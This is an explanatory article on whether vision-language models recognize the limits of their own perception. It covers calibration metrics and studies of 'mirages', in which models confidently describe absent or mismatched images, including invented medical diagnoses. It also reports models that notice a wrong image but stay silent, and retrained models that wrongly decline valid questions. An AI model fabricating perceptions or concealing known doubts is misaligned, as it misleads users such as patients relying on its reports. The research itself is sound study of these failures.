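# Do AI Models Know the Limits of Their Own Perception?

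## How models see, recall and state confidence

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. People use these models to read receipts and charts, answer factual questions from memory and search long documents. The models tend to state mistakes, such as a misread digit, as confidently as correct answers.

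Metacognition is psychology's term for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. Researchers also apply it to the question of whether a model can detect that one of its own judgments is unreliable, and whether it then reports this. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed this research, which accelerated around 2023. They found no settled definition of metacognition for language models, and they judge the models' overall ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones to be weak to moderate.

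What a model could detect depends on what reaches it, so it helps to follow an image from the file to the answer.

### From pixels to the language model

Before an image reaches the model, the provider's software usually shrinks it if it exceeds a maximum size. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who send images to Claude models, lists limits of 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1,568 patches (squares of 28 by 28 pixels) in total for older models. For Claude 4.7 and later, the limits are 2,576 pixels and 4,784 patches. A 4K screenshot of 3840 × 2160 pixels shrinks to 1456 × 819 on the older models, about a seventh of the original pixels, and to 2576 × 1449 on the newer ones.

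The model then divides the image into a grid of patches. A neural network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of roughly a thousand numbers, and mixes information between patches so that each vector also reflects its surroundings. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 3 takes an image of 896 × 896 pixels and cuts it into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 4,096 vectors. It then averages neighboring vectors until 256 remain, each representing a block of 56 × 56 pixels. Other models compress less. By the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL reduces the same image to 1,024 vectors, and its successor Qwen3-VL reduces it to 784.

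One more component stands between the encoder and the language model. The connector, a small network, converts the encoder's vectors to the length that the language model uses for words, and in many models it does the merging as well. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole chain as a composition of functions:

$$\text{VLM}(x,\sigma)=\text{LM}\big(\text{FLAT}(\text{CONN}(\psi(x)),\,\phi(\sigma))\big)$$

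$x$ is the image and $\sigma$ is the question's text. The encoder $\psi$ turns the image into vectors, CONN is the connector, $\phi$ turns the words into vectors, FLAT joins the two sets into one sequence, and LM is the language model that continues the sequence. The image has no special status in the joined sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in Qwen2.5-VL as sitting in the context like any other token's vector.

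Models differ in how they feed images to the language model. Llama 3.2 uses separate attention layers. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, giving fine visual features a second path into it.

### Where detail can disappear

Shrinking an image always discards detail, and it happens more often than the headline limits suggest. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of a scanned A4 page of 1075 × 1520 pixels. Both sides are under the 1,568-pixel limit, but the page needs 2,145 patches, so for an older model the software reduces it to 924 × 1307. It does this without notice unless the developer has asked for an error instead. Claude receives no metadata from the file, and OpenAI states that its models do not process file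 names or metadata either. The language model therefore gets a smaller picture with no note that a sharper one existed. Newer defaults allow larger images. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra keeps nearly all images at full size and rejects those that need more than 30,000 patches, though its "low" setting still shrinks everything to fit 512 × 512 pixels.

The effects of merging and of the connector are harder to determine. Li and colleagues compared each image's nearest neighbors, the images with the most similar vectors, before and after the connector. Only about half the neighbors stayed the same in LLaVA and Idefics2, two open research models, and nearly 90% changed in Qwen2.5-VL. But a change in neighbors evidently doesn't have to mean a loss of information. When the researchers used the vectors to search for matching photographs of birds, Qwen2.5-VL's vectors worked better after the connector. The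 share of searches with a match in the top five rose from 12% to 26%. The search got worse for the other two models.

In a second, more direct test, Li and colleagues trained a network to rebuild the encoder's vectors from the connector's output and looked at where it failed. LLaVA answered less accurately when the patches that held the answer were hard to rebuild, but Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relation. They add that a poor reconstruction may reflect the limits of the reconstruction network rather than a loss in the connector.

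Visual detail can also make it all the way through a model without affecting the answer. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal vectors. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), probes read the positions of objects from the vision encoders of three models with 100% accuracy, but never did as well on the layers of the language models. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each picture that the question was about, and studied 83 samples on which the blur barely changed Qwen3-VL's output. Probes on the encoders of six models told blurred from clean images 72–79% of the time (chance is 50%), but the models' top answer token changed in only 2–11% of cases.

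Qwen3-VL's figure is low partly because Zhang chose the samples where the blur affected that model least. The other five models behaved much the same, even though the samples weren't chosen by their responses. An answer can also be right even if the blur doesn't affect it. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about which objects are present, Qwen3-VL got about nine in ten right among the fifth of samples where the blur affected it least.

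A model's ability to recognize that it may be wrong depends heavily on which of these two failures occurred. If resizing has erased the small print, later stages of the model never receive the missing letters, and the model could at best infer from the general look of the page that the text is illegible. If the encoder registers a detail that the answer ignores, the system still contains evidence of the error, and better training might enable the model to use it.

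Scale reduces the problem without removing it. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 open models on high-resolution images and fitted their error rate $L$ to

$$L(N,R)=e_\infty+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{R^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the size of the language model, $R$ is the number of visual tokens (the vectors that enter it), and $e_\infty$ is the error that would remain however large both became. The other letters are fitted constants. For most kinds of text reading the floor was close to zero. For reasoning about scenes in aerial photographs it was 0.78. Following each question through each series of models, Zhao and colleagues found that 31% of these pairs stayed below 20% accuracy on average across all sizes and resolutions. Their largest model has 72 billion parameters and is well behind the current leaders, so the exact share will have changed.

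### Recalling a fact and reading one

"Retrieval" of facts can mean two very different operations, recall and reading. Recall draws on the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training. The weights hold no entry to look up, so the model produces the words that its training makes probable, and the same process can produce a true date or an invented one. Reading draws on documents in the model's context, which the user pasted in or a search system fetched (engineers call the latter retrieval-augmented generation). These documents are sources that anyone can open.

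A model recalling from memory tends to fail on rare facts, where it gives a plausible, related name instead of the right one. A model reading a page fails when the search has returned the wrong page, when the right page lacks the answer, or when the model fills the gap from its weights and presents the result as if it came from the page. Useful doubt therefore requires judging what the weights hold in the first case and what the text contains in the second, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

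Ding, Ni and Bi (2025) point out in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* that a system able to recognize gaps in its own knowledge could search only when it needs to, saving time and money. These gaps are harder to locate when an answer depends on both perception and recall. To name the architect of a building in a photograph, a model must first identify the building and then recall who designed it. A single confidence figure covers both steps and does not show which one is weak.

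### Four places to look for doubt

Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. Asking is the most direct method and needs no technical access, but the result depends heavily on the wording and timing of the request. Ding and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL questions about pictures that also required outside knowledge. The model was confident and wrong in 14% of cases when it gave its answer and confidence together, and in 67% when they asked for its confidence in a second turn. They suggest that in the second turn, the model's earlier answer serves as false evidence that the answer is correct.

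Token probability is the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. For a multiple-choice question, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, take the model's log-probability $z_k$ for each option label and rescale:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

The model's confidence is the probability $p_k$ it assigns to the chosen option. Dang and colleagues found that this probability often differs from the confidence the model states. The measure is harder to interpret for longer answers, because a model may be certain of a fact but divide the probability among several ways of phrasing it.

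Outsiders cannot always get a model's token probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the field for log-probabilities as always empty. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message rejecting requests for them on reasoning models. Much of the published evidence on token probability therefore comes from open models.

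Checking whether repeated answers agree avoids the problem of phrasing. Ding and colleagues took one answer with the randomness switched off, sampled ten more with it switched on, and had a small language model judge how many meant the same thing. The method requires eleven answers instead of one, plus the judging, and it misses consistent errors, because a model that misreads a sign the same way every time will still give answers that agree.

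Researchers can also train a probe on a model's activations, the vectors it computes on its way to an answer, to predict whether the answer will be wrong. This requires access to the model's internals, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. But a probe can detect information that doesn't appear in the output. Zhang argues that neither token probability nor stated confidence can separate a confident answer that used the picture from one that ignored it, because both are downstream of the encoder. Zhang shows six samples on which three models were all wrong with a token probability above 99%, although blurring the relevant region hardly changed their output.

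Ding and colleagues compared the first three signals in three open models and found stated confidence the least reliable. They reduced each signal to "sure" or "unsure" and counted how often it matched the correctness of the answer. On this measure, a method that detects errors may score no higher than one that marks every answer "unsure". On one benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 gave up every answer when told "I don't think your answer is right", and this scored 0.90 because about 90% of its answers were wrong. Agreement across samples also scored 0.90 on that benchmark.

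### Calibration and discrimination

Better measures keep two properties apart. Take $n$ answers, and let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ its correctness, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $c$, a fraction $c$ of the answers given at that confidence are right:

$$P(y=1\mid \text{confidence}=c)=c$$

Discrimination, which Liu and colleagues call sensitivity, is the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

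The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin $B_m$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Zero is the best value. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, since overconfidence and underconfidence within one bin cancel out.

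The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

It mixes calibration and discrimination in one number, and it also depends on how often the model is right.

AUROC measures discrimination alone. Pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right one has the higher confidence, with ties worth half. If there are $n_1$ right answers and $n_0$ wrong ones,

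$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Big)$$

A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is what random confidence would give. (Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, offers related measures that also allow for how well the model does the task itself.)

Now consider a model that answers 100 questions, gets 90 right and says "90%" every time. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.9, so its ECE is zero. There are 90 × 10 = 900 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 450/900 = 0.5. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated and never identifies an error. Compare a second model with the same accuracy that says "70%" whenever it is right and "60%" whenever it is wrong:

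| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.5 |
| 70% when right, 60% when wrong | 0.33 | 0.117 | 1 |

The second model scores worse on both ECE and the Brier score, but a reader who rechecked every answer it marked 60% would catch all ten errors. Anyone who has seen its record can also easily correct its numbers by relabeling 70% as "right" and 60% as "wrong", while no relabeling helps the first model.

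A published gain in calibration therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. One step in Dang and colleagues' method adds the same constant to every score before converting the scores to probabilities, so that average confidence matches average accuracy. They note that this doesn't change the ranking of answers. If a model is right 90% of the time but always states 60% confidence, the same step would cut its calibration error from 0.30 to zero and leave its AUROC at 0.5.

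AUROC can also make a model look better than it is. In a test that mixes sharp photographs with very dark ones, any system that lowers its confidence for dark pictures will score well. That signal is useful in such a test, but a light meter could provide it without any special knowledge of the model.

### Three questions for every case

On any task, a model's self-knowledge is useful to the user only if it meets three conditions. First, a measurable signal in the model's activations, its token probabilities or the spread of its repeated answers must separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Second, the model's wording must reflect that signal. Third, the wording must help the reader decide what to trust.

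A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the next. The encoders in Zhang's study registered a blur that the answers did not reflect. Liu and colleagues report that leading models largely fail to express their internal uncertainty faithfully, even with specialized prompts. Even faithful wording would not be enough, because a model that is internally certain of a misreading would report certainty. The answer to the third question depends on what a reader can do with the wording. If an assistant ends every image description with a warning that it may contain mistakes, the warning is true, but it helps the reader find those mistakes no more than the model that always says "90%" does.

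## Questions about images that were never supplied

The simplest test of whether a model can tell that it isn't seeing something is to ask it about a picture without sending one. The language model then receives the text of the question but no image vectors, which makes this the easiest case to recognize. A model fails the test if it describes a picture anyway.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave this test to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They call the failure a mirage, meaning that the model describes an image it never received without expressing doubt or indicating that the description is hypothetical. They distinguish this from the usual kind of hallucination, in which a model adds a false detail to an image it did receive. In a mirage, the model invents the image itself and bases the rest of the conversation on it, though its answer may still be correct.

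### The Phantom-0 questions

Phantom-0, a question set by Asadi and colleagues, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from X-rays and tissue slides to license plates, floor plans and paintings. One is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent each question as plain text through the models' APIs, with no further instructions. If a question could also make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image." GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. Because GPT-5 checked only for these two things, a one-word answer with no visual description would also count as a mirage.

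The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas license plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to name the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with textbook features. Gemini 3 Pro reported that an absent newspaper was in Spanish under one setting and in Chinese under another.

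The mirage rate rose when Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. Evaluators often use such instructions because they improve accuracy when there is an image. With no image, the instruction raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

The invented medical findings leaned toward disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of absent image (a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide), 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single results, but the diseases together outnumbered them. Heart attack, melanoma and carcinoma came up often. A patient whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could receive a diagnosis of melanoma. Models can also give false reassurance. GPT-5 answered one Phantom-0 question with a structured radiology report describing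 a normal chest, although it had received no image.

### Benchmark scores without the images

If models can describe pictures they don't have, they may also be able to pass visual exams without them. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks of questions about images and videos, once normally and once with the visual input left out and the prompts unchanged. They define

$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}\times 100\%$$

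On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks toward the high end.

These percentages include lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no benchmark, random guessing gets half the questions right, so a model that scores 80% with images would have a mirage score of about 63% even if the text gave no clues. The raw accuracies are more informative. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with up to five options, GPT-5.1 got 44% right without images and 62% with them. Random guessing among five options gets 20%, so the text clearly helped. Gemini 3 Pro got 32% without images and 69% with them, so the images added more than the text had supplied. This seems to conflict with the paper's statement that the reverse held for every pairing of model and benchmark, though the two figures may come from different runs.

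The researchers trained a small text-only version of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-ray questions, with the images removed. On new test questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that cited features of the X-rays, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's reference explanations.

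The text model was trained on 100,000 questions built in the same way as the test, while the radiologists had no such preparation. It learned patterns in the exam, such as which options tend to be right for which wording, so the result doesn't show that a text model can practice radiology. But it does show that neither a high score nor a fluent account of an image proves that a model has looked at it.

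Asadi and colleagues propose to repair benchmarks by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On three benchmarks, this left about a quarter of the questions, and accuracy with images fell. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, for example, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, which suggests that the filter removes too much. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one of them will be right 49% of the time ($1-0.8^3$), so the filter would also delete about half of the questions that do require the image. The remaining questions are disproportionately those whose text points to a wrong answer. The researchers caution against reading the filtered scores as absolute measures.

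### Why accuracy fell when GPT-5.1 was told to guess

To find questions that can be answered without their images, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving the image out silently. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried when it was told that "the image has been removed for this question" and asked for a best guess with a reason. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better without the notice in 23 subjects, better with it in five, and equally well in two.

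They conclude that GPT-5.1 works differently depending on whether it is told to guess. When told to guess, it reasons openly from the question and eliminates implausible options. When it isn't told that the image is missing, it behaves as if there were one, and also draws on undocumented statistical patterns in the benchmark without mentioning them. Inventing an image can help it use these patterns if the image resembles those that usually accompany such a question. In a related test, merely naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that some of these patterns, or some of the questions themselves, were in its training data.

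The comparison involves only GPT-5.1, and the added text did more than tell the model that the image was missing. It also told the model to rely on its knowledge and write out a reason, and it departed from the questions' usual format, which might make memorized answers harder to reproduce. The researchers acknowledge that the two-modes explanation is an inference from scores. Whatever the cause, GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was correctly told that the image was missing. Training or selecting models on accuracy alone would therefore favor answers based on an imaginary picture.

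### Is the model just going along with the question?

A skeptic could object that the models aren't mistaken. Someone who asks what a chest X-ray shows implies that there is one, and a model trained to be helpful may go along with that premise, as it would in a role-play.

Parts of the evidence are open to the objection that the prompts pushed the models to answer. Five of the six benchmark prompts told the models that they "MUST select exactly one answer", and the sixth demanded a word or short phrase, so admitting that there was no image would have broken the instructions. The prompt in the diagnosis experiment falsely stated that there was one attachment. The basic Phantom-0 test had neither problem, although its questions still presuppose a picture. Asadi and colleagues also noticed fewer mirages in the companies' chat applications than through the programming interfaces, but adding a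 line that stated the number of attachments brought them back.

One way to test the objection is to make the premise true and then ask the model directly. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, always supplied an image. In a quarter of cases it was the right one. In the others it was a black rectangle, a wrong image of the same kind (another chest X-ray, say) or a wrong image of some other kind. They put the questions to 14 models in two ways, first plainly and then with a request to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank as well as answering. Their mirage rate divides by all inputs, including the valid ones, so it cannot exceed 75%. Multiplying it by 4/3 gives the share of invalid images on which the model went ahead:

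| Model | Plain question | Asked to classify the image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 100% | 79% |
| BLIP2-OPT-2.7B | 100% | 100% |

The first column is probably too high, because for plain questions the judge looked only for expressions of uncertainty. A model that calmly described the wrong picture for what it was could still count as having produced a mirage. Even so, the gap between the columns is large for the stronger models, and it supports the skeptic to a degree: these models can usually recognize that an image doesn't fit the question, and they usually don't mention it unless someone asks. The weaker models often cannot recognize it at all. (One model, Phi-3.5-Vision, got a low mirage rate by calling nearly every image unrelated.)

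The distinction makes little difference to a user, since a description of a tumor reads the same whether the model was playing along or had failed to notice the problem. It does matter for the remedy, because a better encoder won't help a model that can already tell that the image is wrong. In *Mirage Probes* (2026), Ben-Levi and colleagues trained probes to test whether a model's activations reflect the problem while it writes the description.

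### What ordinary training rewards

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training objective. Vision-language models learn from examples that consist of an image $V$, a question $Q$ and an answer $A$. For each example, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Now compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The average loss of the first is the entropy $H(A\mid Q,V)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains once both question and image are known. The average loss of the second is $H(A\mid Q)$, the uncertainty that remains once only the question is known. The difference is

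$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is the information the image adds about the answer when the question is already known, and it equals the entire penalty for answering without the image.

Take yes-or-no questions of the type "Is there a fracture?", and suppose that the text alone makes one answer 90% likely every time, while the image always settles the matter. With the image, no uncertainty remains. Without it, the uncertainty is

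$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.137+0.332\approx 0.47\text{ bits}$$

When two answers are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A model that learns patterns in the text well enough to get 90% of the answers right can reduce its loss to 0.47 bits, and the image can supply only that remainder. If the text gave 99% accuracy, only 0.08 bits would remain. A model that ignored the image could still be perfectly calibrated by always reporting 90% confidence when it is right 90% of the time, but any claim to have seen a fracture would be false.

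The penalty is still greater than zero, so in principle training favors a model that uses the image. Ahmed and colleagues argue that in practice training favors answering from text, because the language model is trained extensively on text before it is trained on any images, so answering from text works first. The strength of this effect must vary by subject, since having the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points across the ten kinds of material they tested.

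The second half of their argument doesn't depend on models ignoring images. Ordinary training data contain no examples in which the image is missing or belongs to another question. The loss therefore places no constraint on what the model does in that situation, and a model that uses every real image perfectly could still produce mirages. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it fills the gap by averaging over the images that would be likely, given the question:

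$$p(a\mid q,\varnothing)=\int p(a\mid q,v)\,\hat p(v\mid q)\,dv$$

Here $\varnothing$ stands for the absent image and $\hat p(v\mid q)$ for the images that the training data make probable for question $q$. In effect, the model answers as if it had been shown a typical image for the question. This would also explain the skew toward disease, because people tend to collect and publish medical images that show something noteworthy. The formula is an assumption about how models generalize, and nobody has yet traced this averaging inside a model.

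### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues draw a fix from each half of the argument and combine the two in a method they call TIDE. In the first stage, they show the model a question with five candidate images (or sets of images) and train the connector to match the question to the right one. In the second stage, they train small add-on modules in the language model on four versions of each question. One version has the right image and the normal answer. The other three replace the right image with a black image, a wrong image of the same kind or a wrong image of another kind, and their target answer says that the question can't be answered from this image. The training set has 12,000 examples, four for each of 3,000 questions.

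They tested the result on 1,000 new questions, again in four versions. A second model, GPT-5.5, judged the responses using captions of the images actually shown, so that a response that correctly described a wrong image didn't count as a mirage. Across 15 configurations (ten models, three of them trained more than once from different random seeds), the share of invalid images that led to a mirage fell from 45.0–88.2% before training to 2.9–18.1% after. The true rates are probably lower both before and after training, because the judge labeled too many responses as mirages. When human annotators checked a sample of 420 responses, they found that the judge had caught nearly all the mirages, but they agreed with only about 60% of its mirage labels.

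The improvement carried over to MMStar, a benchmark the researchers had not used for training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate on it fell from 0.380 to 0.052, with no loss of accuracy. The training also made the model much less sensitive to pressure from the prompt. An instruction to answer directly doubled the original model's mirage rate, from 0.447 to 0.899, but raised the trained model's rate only from 0.139 to 0.156.

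The remaining mirages occur mostly when the image is the wrong one but of the right kind. Averaged over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate fell from 0.739 to 0.004 for blank images and from 0.237 to 0.035 for images of another kind, but only from 0.375 to 0.244 for images of the same kind. To reject the wrong patient's chest X-ray, a model has to detect that the particular thing the question is about isn't there, whereas it can reject a black rectangle without reading the question. People also found the same-kind cases difficult. The two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 of them, compared with 13 of 140 blank ones.

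The training also increases false abstention, which means declining a question that the supplied image does answer. The rate was 0.026 before training and ranged from 0.035 to 0.250 in the same four runs, and the runs with the fewest mirages declined the most valid questions. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, the mirage rate dropped to 0.029, but the model declined 44% of the valid questions and its accuracy on them fell from 0.529 to 0.359. Runs that differ only in their random seed can thus decline questions at very different rates. Developers can adjust this after training by making the first word of a refusal less probable. In one run, this cut false abstention from 0.292 to 0.100 and left the mirage rate at 0.103.

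To find out which examples mattered, Ahmed and colleagues repeated the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different training sets:

| Training examples | Mirage rate, all invalid images | Blank | Wrong, same kind | Wrong, other kind | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.447 | 0.724 | 0.372 | 0.246 | 0.016 |
| Right images only | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.000 |
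| Right and blank images | 0.611 | 0.000 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.000 |
| Right images and both wrong kinds | 0.128 | 0.218 | 0.150 | 0.016 | 0.264 |
| All four versions | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.170 | 0.014 | 0.222 |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 0.773 | 0.912 | 0.720 | 0.688 | 0.004 |

Training only on correct images more than doubled the mirage rate, as expected if a model learns to answer whatever it is given. Training it to refuse didn't help either when every image was valid. The model needed examples that paired bad images with refusals, and training on blank images didn't help it handle wrong ones.

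These results support the second half of the theory better than the first. The matching stage alone raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 0.450 to 0.726, and a version closer to the mathematics left it near its original level. The small penalty for ignoring images may partly cause mirages, but the researchers have shown how to fix only the missing examples. Larger models do somewhat better even without special training. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the mirage rate falls from 0.450 at 7 billion parameters to 0.281 at 72 billion.

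It's unclear how much self-knowledge this involves. TIDE ties the refusal to whether the image supports the question, and a model could learn that without estimating how likely it is to be wrong. There is some sign of a broader effect, since the trained model's abstention rate rose from 0.292 to 0.630 as the researchers blurred valid images.

### Checking the image from outside

A separate program can also make the check. When there is no image at all, a line of code that looks for an attachment is enough. For blank and wrong images, Miah and colleagues built a detector around CLIP, an older model trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The detector compares the question's vector with the vectors of the image patches at each layer of CLIP's encoder and averages the ten best matches per layer. With a relevant image, the match should grow stronger toward the later layers.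 The final score is a weighted sum,

$$S=0.50\,s_{\text{final}}+0.25\,s_{\text{late}}+0.15\,s_{\text{gain}}+0.10\,s_{\text{slope}}$$

where $s_{\text{final}}$ is the similarity of the whole image to the question, $s_{\text{late}}$ is the average match in the later half of the layers, $s_{\text{gain}}$ is its increase over the earlier half, and $s_{\text{slope}}$ is the trend across all layers. Below a threshold, the system returns a refusal in place of the model's answer.

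The detector let through 10% of invalid images, after the same conversion by 4/3. A larger system that also used a check for blank images and the model's own classification let through 8–10% with each of the 14 models. Plain similarity seems to account for most of the detector's performance. The final similarity alone separated relevant from irrelevant images with an AUROC of 0.824, about the same as the full score, and the similarity from a newer encoder, SigLIP, reached 0.870.

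Of the signals compared, a probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best, scoring 0.903. The same model's explicit classification of the image scored 0.824. Agreement among repeated answers scored only 0.606, little better than chance, so sampling a model several times is a poor way to detect when it is describing the wrong picture.

None of these figures shows the CLIP score's failure on chest X-rays. When the wrong image was another chest X-ray from the same benchmark, the score had an AUROC of 0.497, which is chance. CLIP can recognize a chest X-ray, but it evidently can't match a question to the right one.

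The detector system, which is an external check, and TIDE, which retrains the model, have similar mirage rates on invalid images (8–10% and 3–18%), but these rates come from different tests and different definitions of a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Miah's, directly compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A check based on SigLIP matched the retrained model's mirage rate of 0.060 with slightly less false abstention (0.258 against 0.292). But the retrained model answered 45% of the valid questions correctly and the checked one 38%, because an external check can only reject answers. On models that started with more mirages, retraining usually performed better.

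Like the light meter, the detector works without any information about the model it protects. A model may also be able to decline to answer a question about a blank image without any information about itself.

### What developers test

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) distinguishes factual hallucinations, which are errors about the world, from situational ones, such as responding to an attachment that the user never provided. It calls the latter "a self-awareness problem". One test consists of 500 prompts that refer to a missing attachment, an unfilled slot in a template or an earlier conversation that never took place. The correct response is to ask for the missing piece. Opus 4.8 did worse on this test than Claude Mythos Preview and slightly worse than Opus 4.7, with overlapping margins of error. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the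 Mythos Preview system card, that model avoided inventing the missing material in 93.8% of cases, compared with 80.8% for the previous best Claude model.

These rates are far better than those on Phantom-0, but the prompts differ. Only some of them concern attachments, and fewer concern images. OpenAI's test for GPT-5 was closer to the one by Asadi and colleagues. It used questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, with the charts removed.

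Anthropic's later system cards measure something broader. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports "input hallucination", which covers misrepresenting files, tool output or earlier messages. The score comes from about 3,200 simulated investigations by other AI models. Opus 5 scored slightly worse than its predecessors, but the difference was within the range of noise. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) states that the model is less likely to hallucinate inputs than earlier ones. Such a score could improve because a model reports existing files more accurately, so it doesn't separately measure how models respond when an image is missing.

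The missing-reference prompts also don't cover the case that TIDE found hardest, an image that is present but wrong. Opus 4.8 is the only model with results for both missing and wrong images. In Anthropic's test, it could ask for whatever was missing. In the test by Miah and colleagues, it received an actual image each time, and it went ahead on 76% of those that were blank or mismatched.

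## Stated confidence when pictures are dark, blurred or compressed

Even the right picture can be of poor quality, like a receipt photographed in a dim restaurant. Refusing every poor picture would reject many that could still support an answer. Ideally, a model's confidence would fall as the picture became harder to read.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested this on two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. The models saw 100 photographs of food and chose the name of each dish from four options. Ferdous damaged the photographs in six ways, each at three strengths: compression, motion blur, darkness, glare, rotation, and resampling (shrinking a picture and enlarging it again). Including the undamaged photographs, there were 19 conditions and 3,800 answers from the two models.

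For each answer from Qwen2-VL-2B, Ferdous compared stated confidence with the average probability of the answer's tokens,

$$c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the answer's $T$ tokens and $x$ is the picture with its question. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. Token probability usually separated right from wrong answers much better. The exception was severe darkness, which left 15% of the brightness and added noise. Accuracy there fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing, while stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and token probability by 0.06.

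SmolVLM's accuracy also fell most in severe darkness, from 0.97 to 0.42. It gave a readable confidence figure in only one of 15 trial attempts, so Ferdous measured only its token probability, which was a weaker guide (AUROC 0.54–0.96).

### What a single error can prove

Ferdous calls the gap between Qwen2-VL-2B's two signals statistically robust in four conditions: no damage, mild darkness, mild resampling and the strongest rotation. Accuracy was 0.99 in each, so each had one wrong answer. With one wrong answer, AUROC is just the share of right answers with higher confidence than the wrong one.

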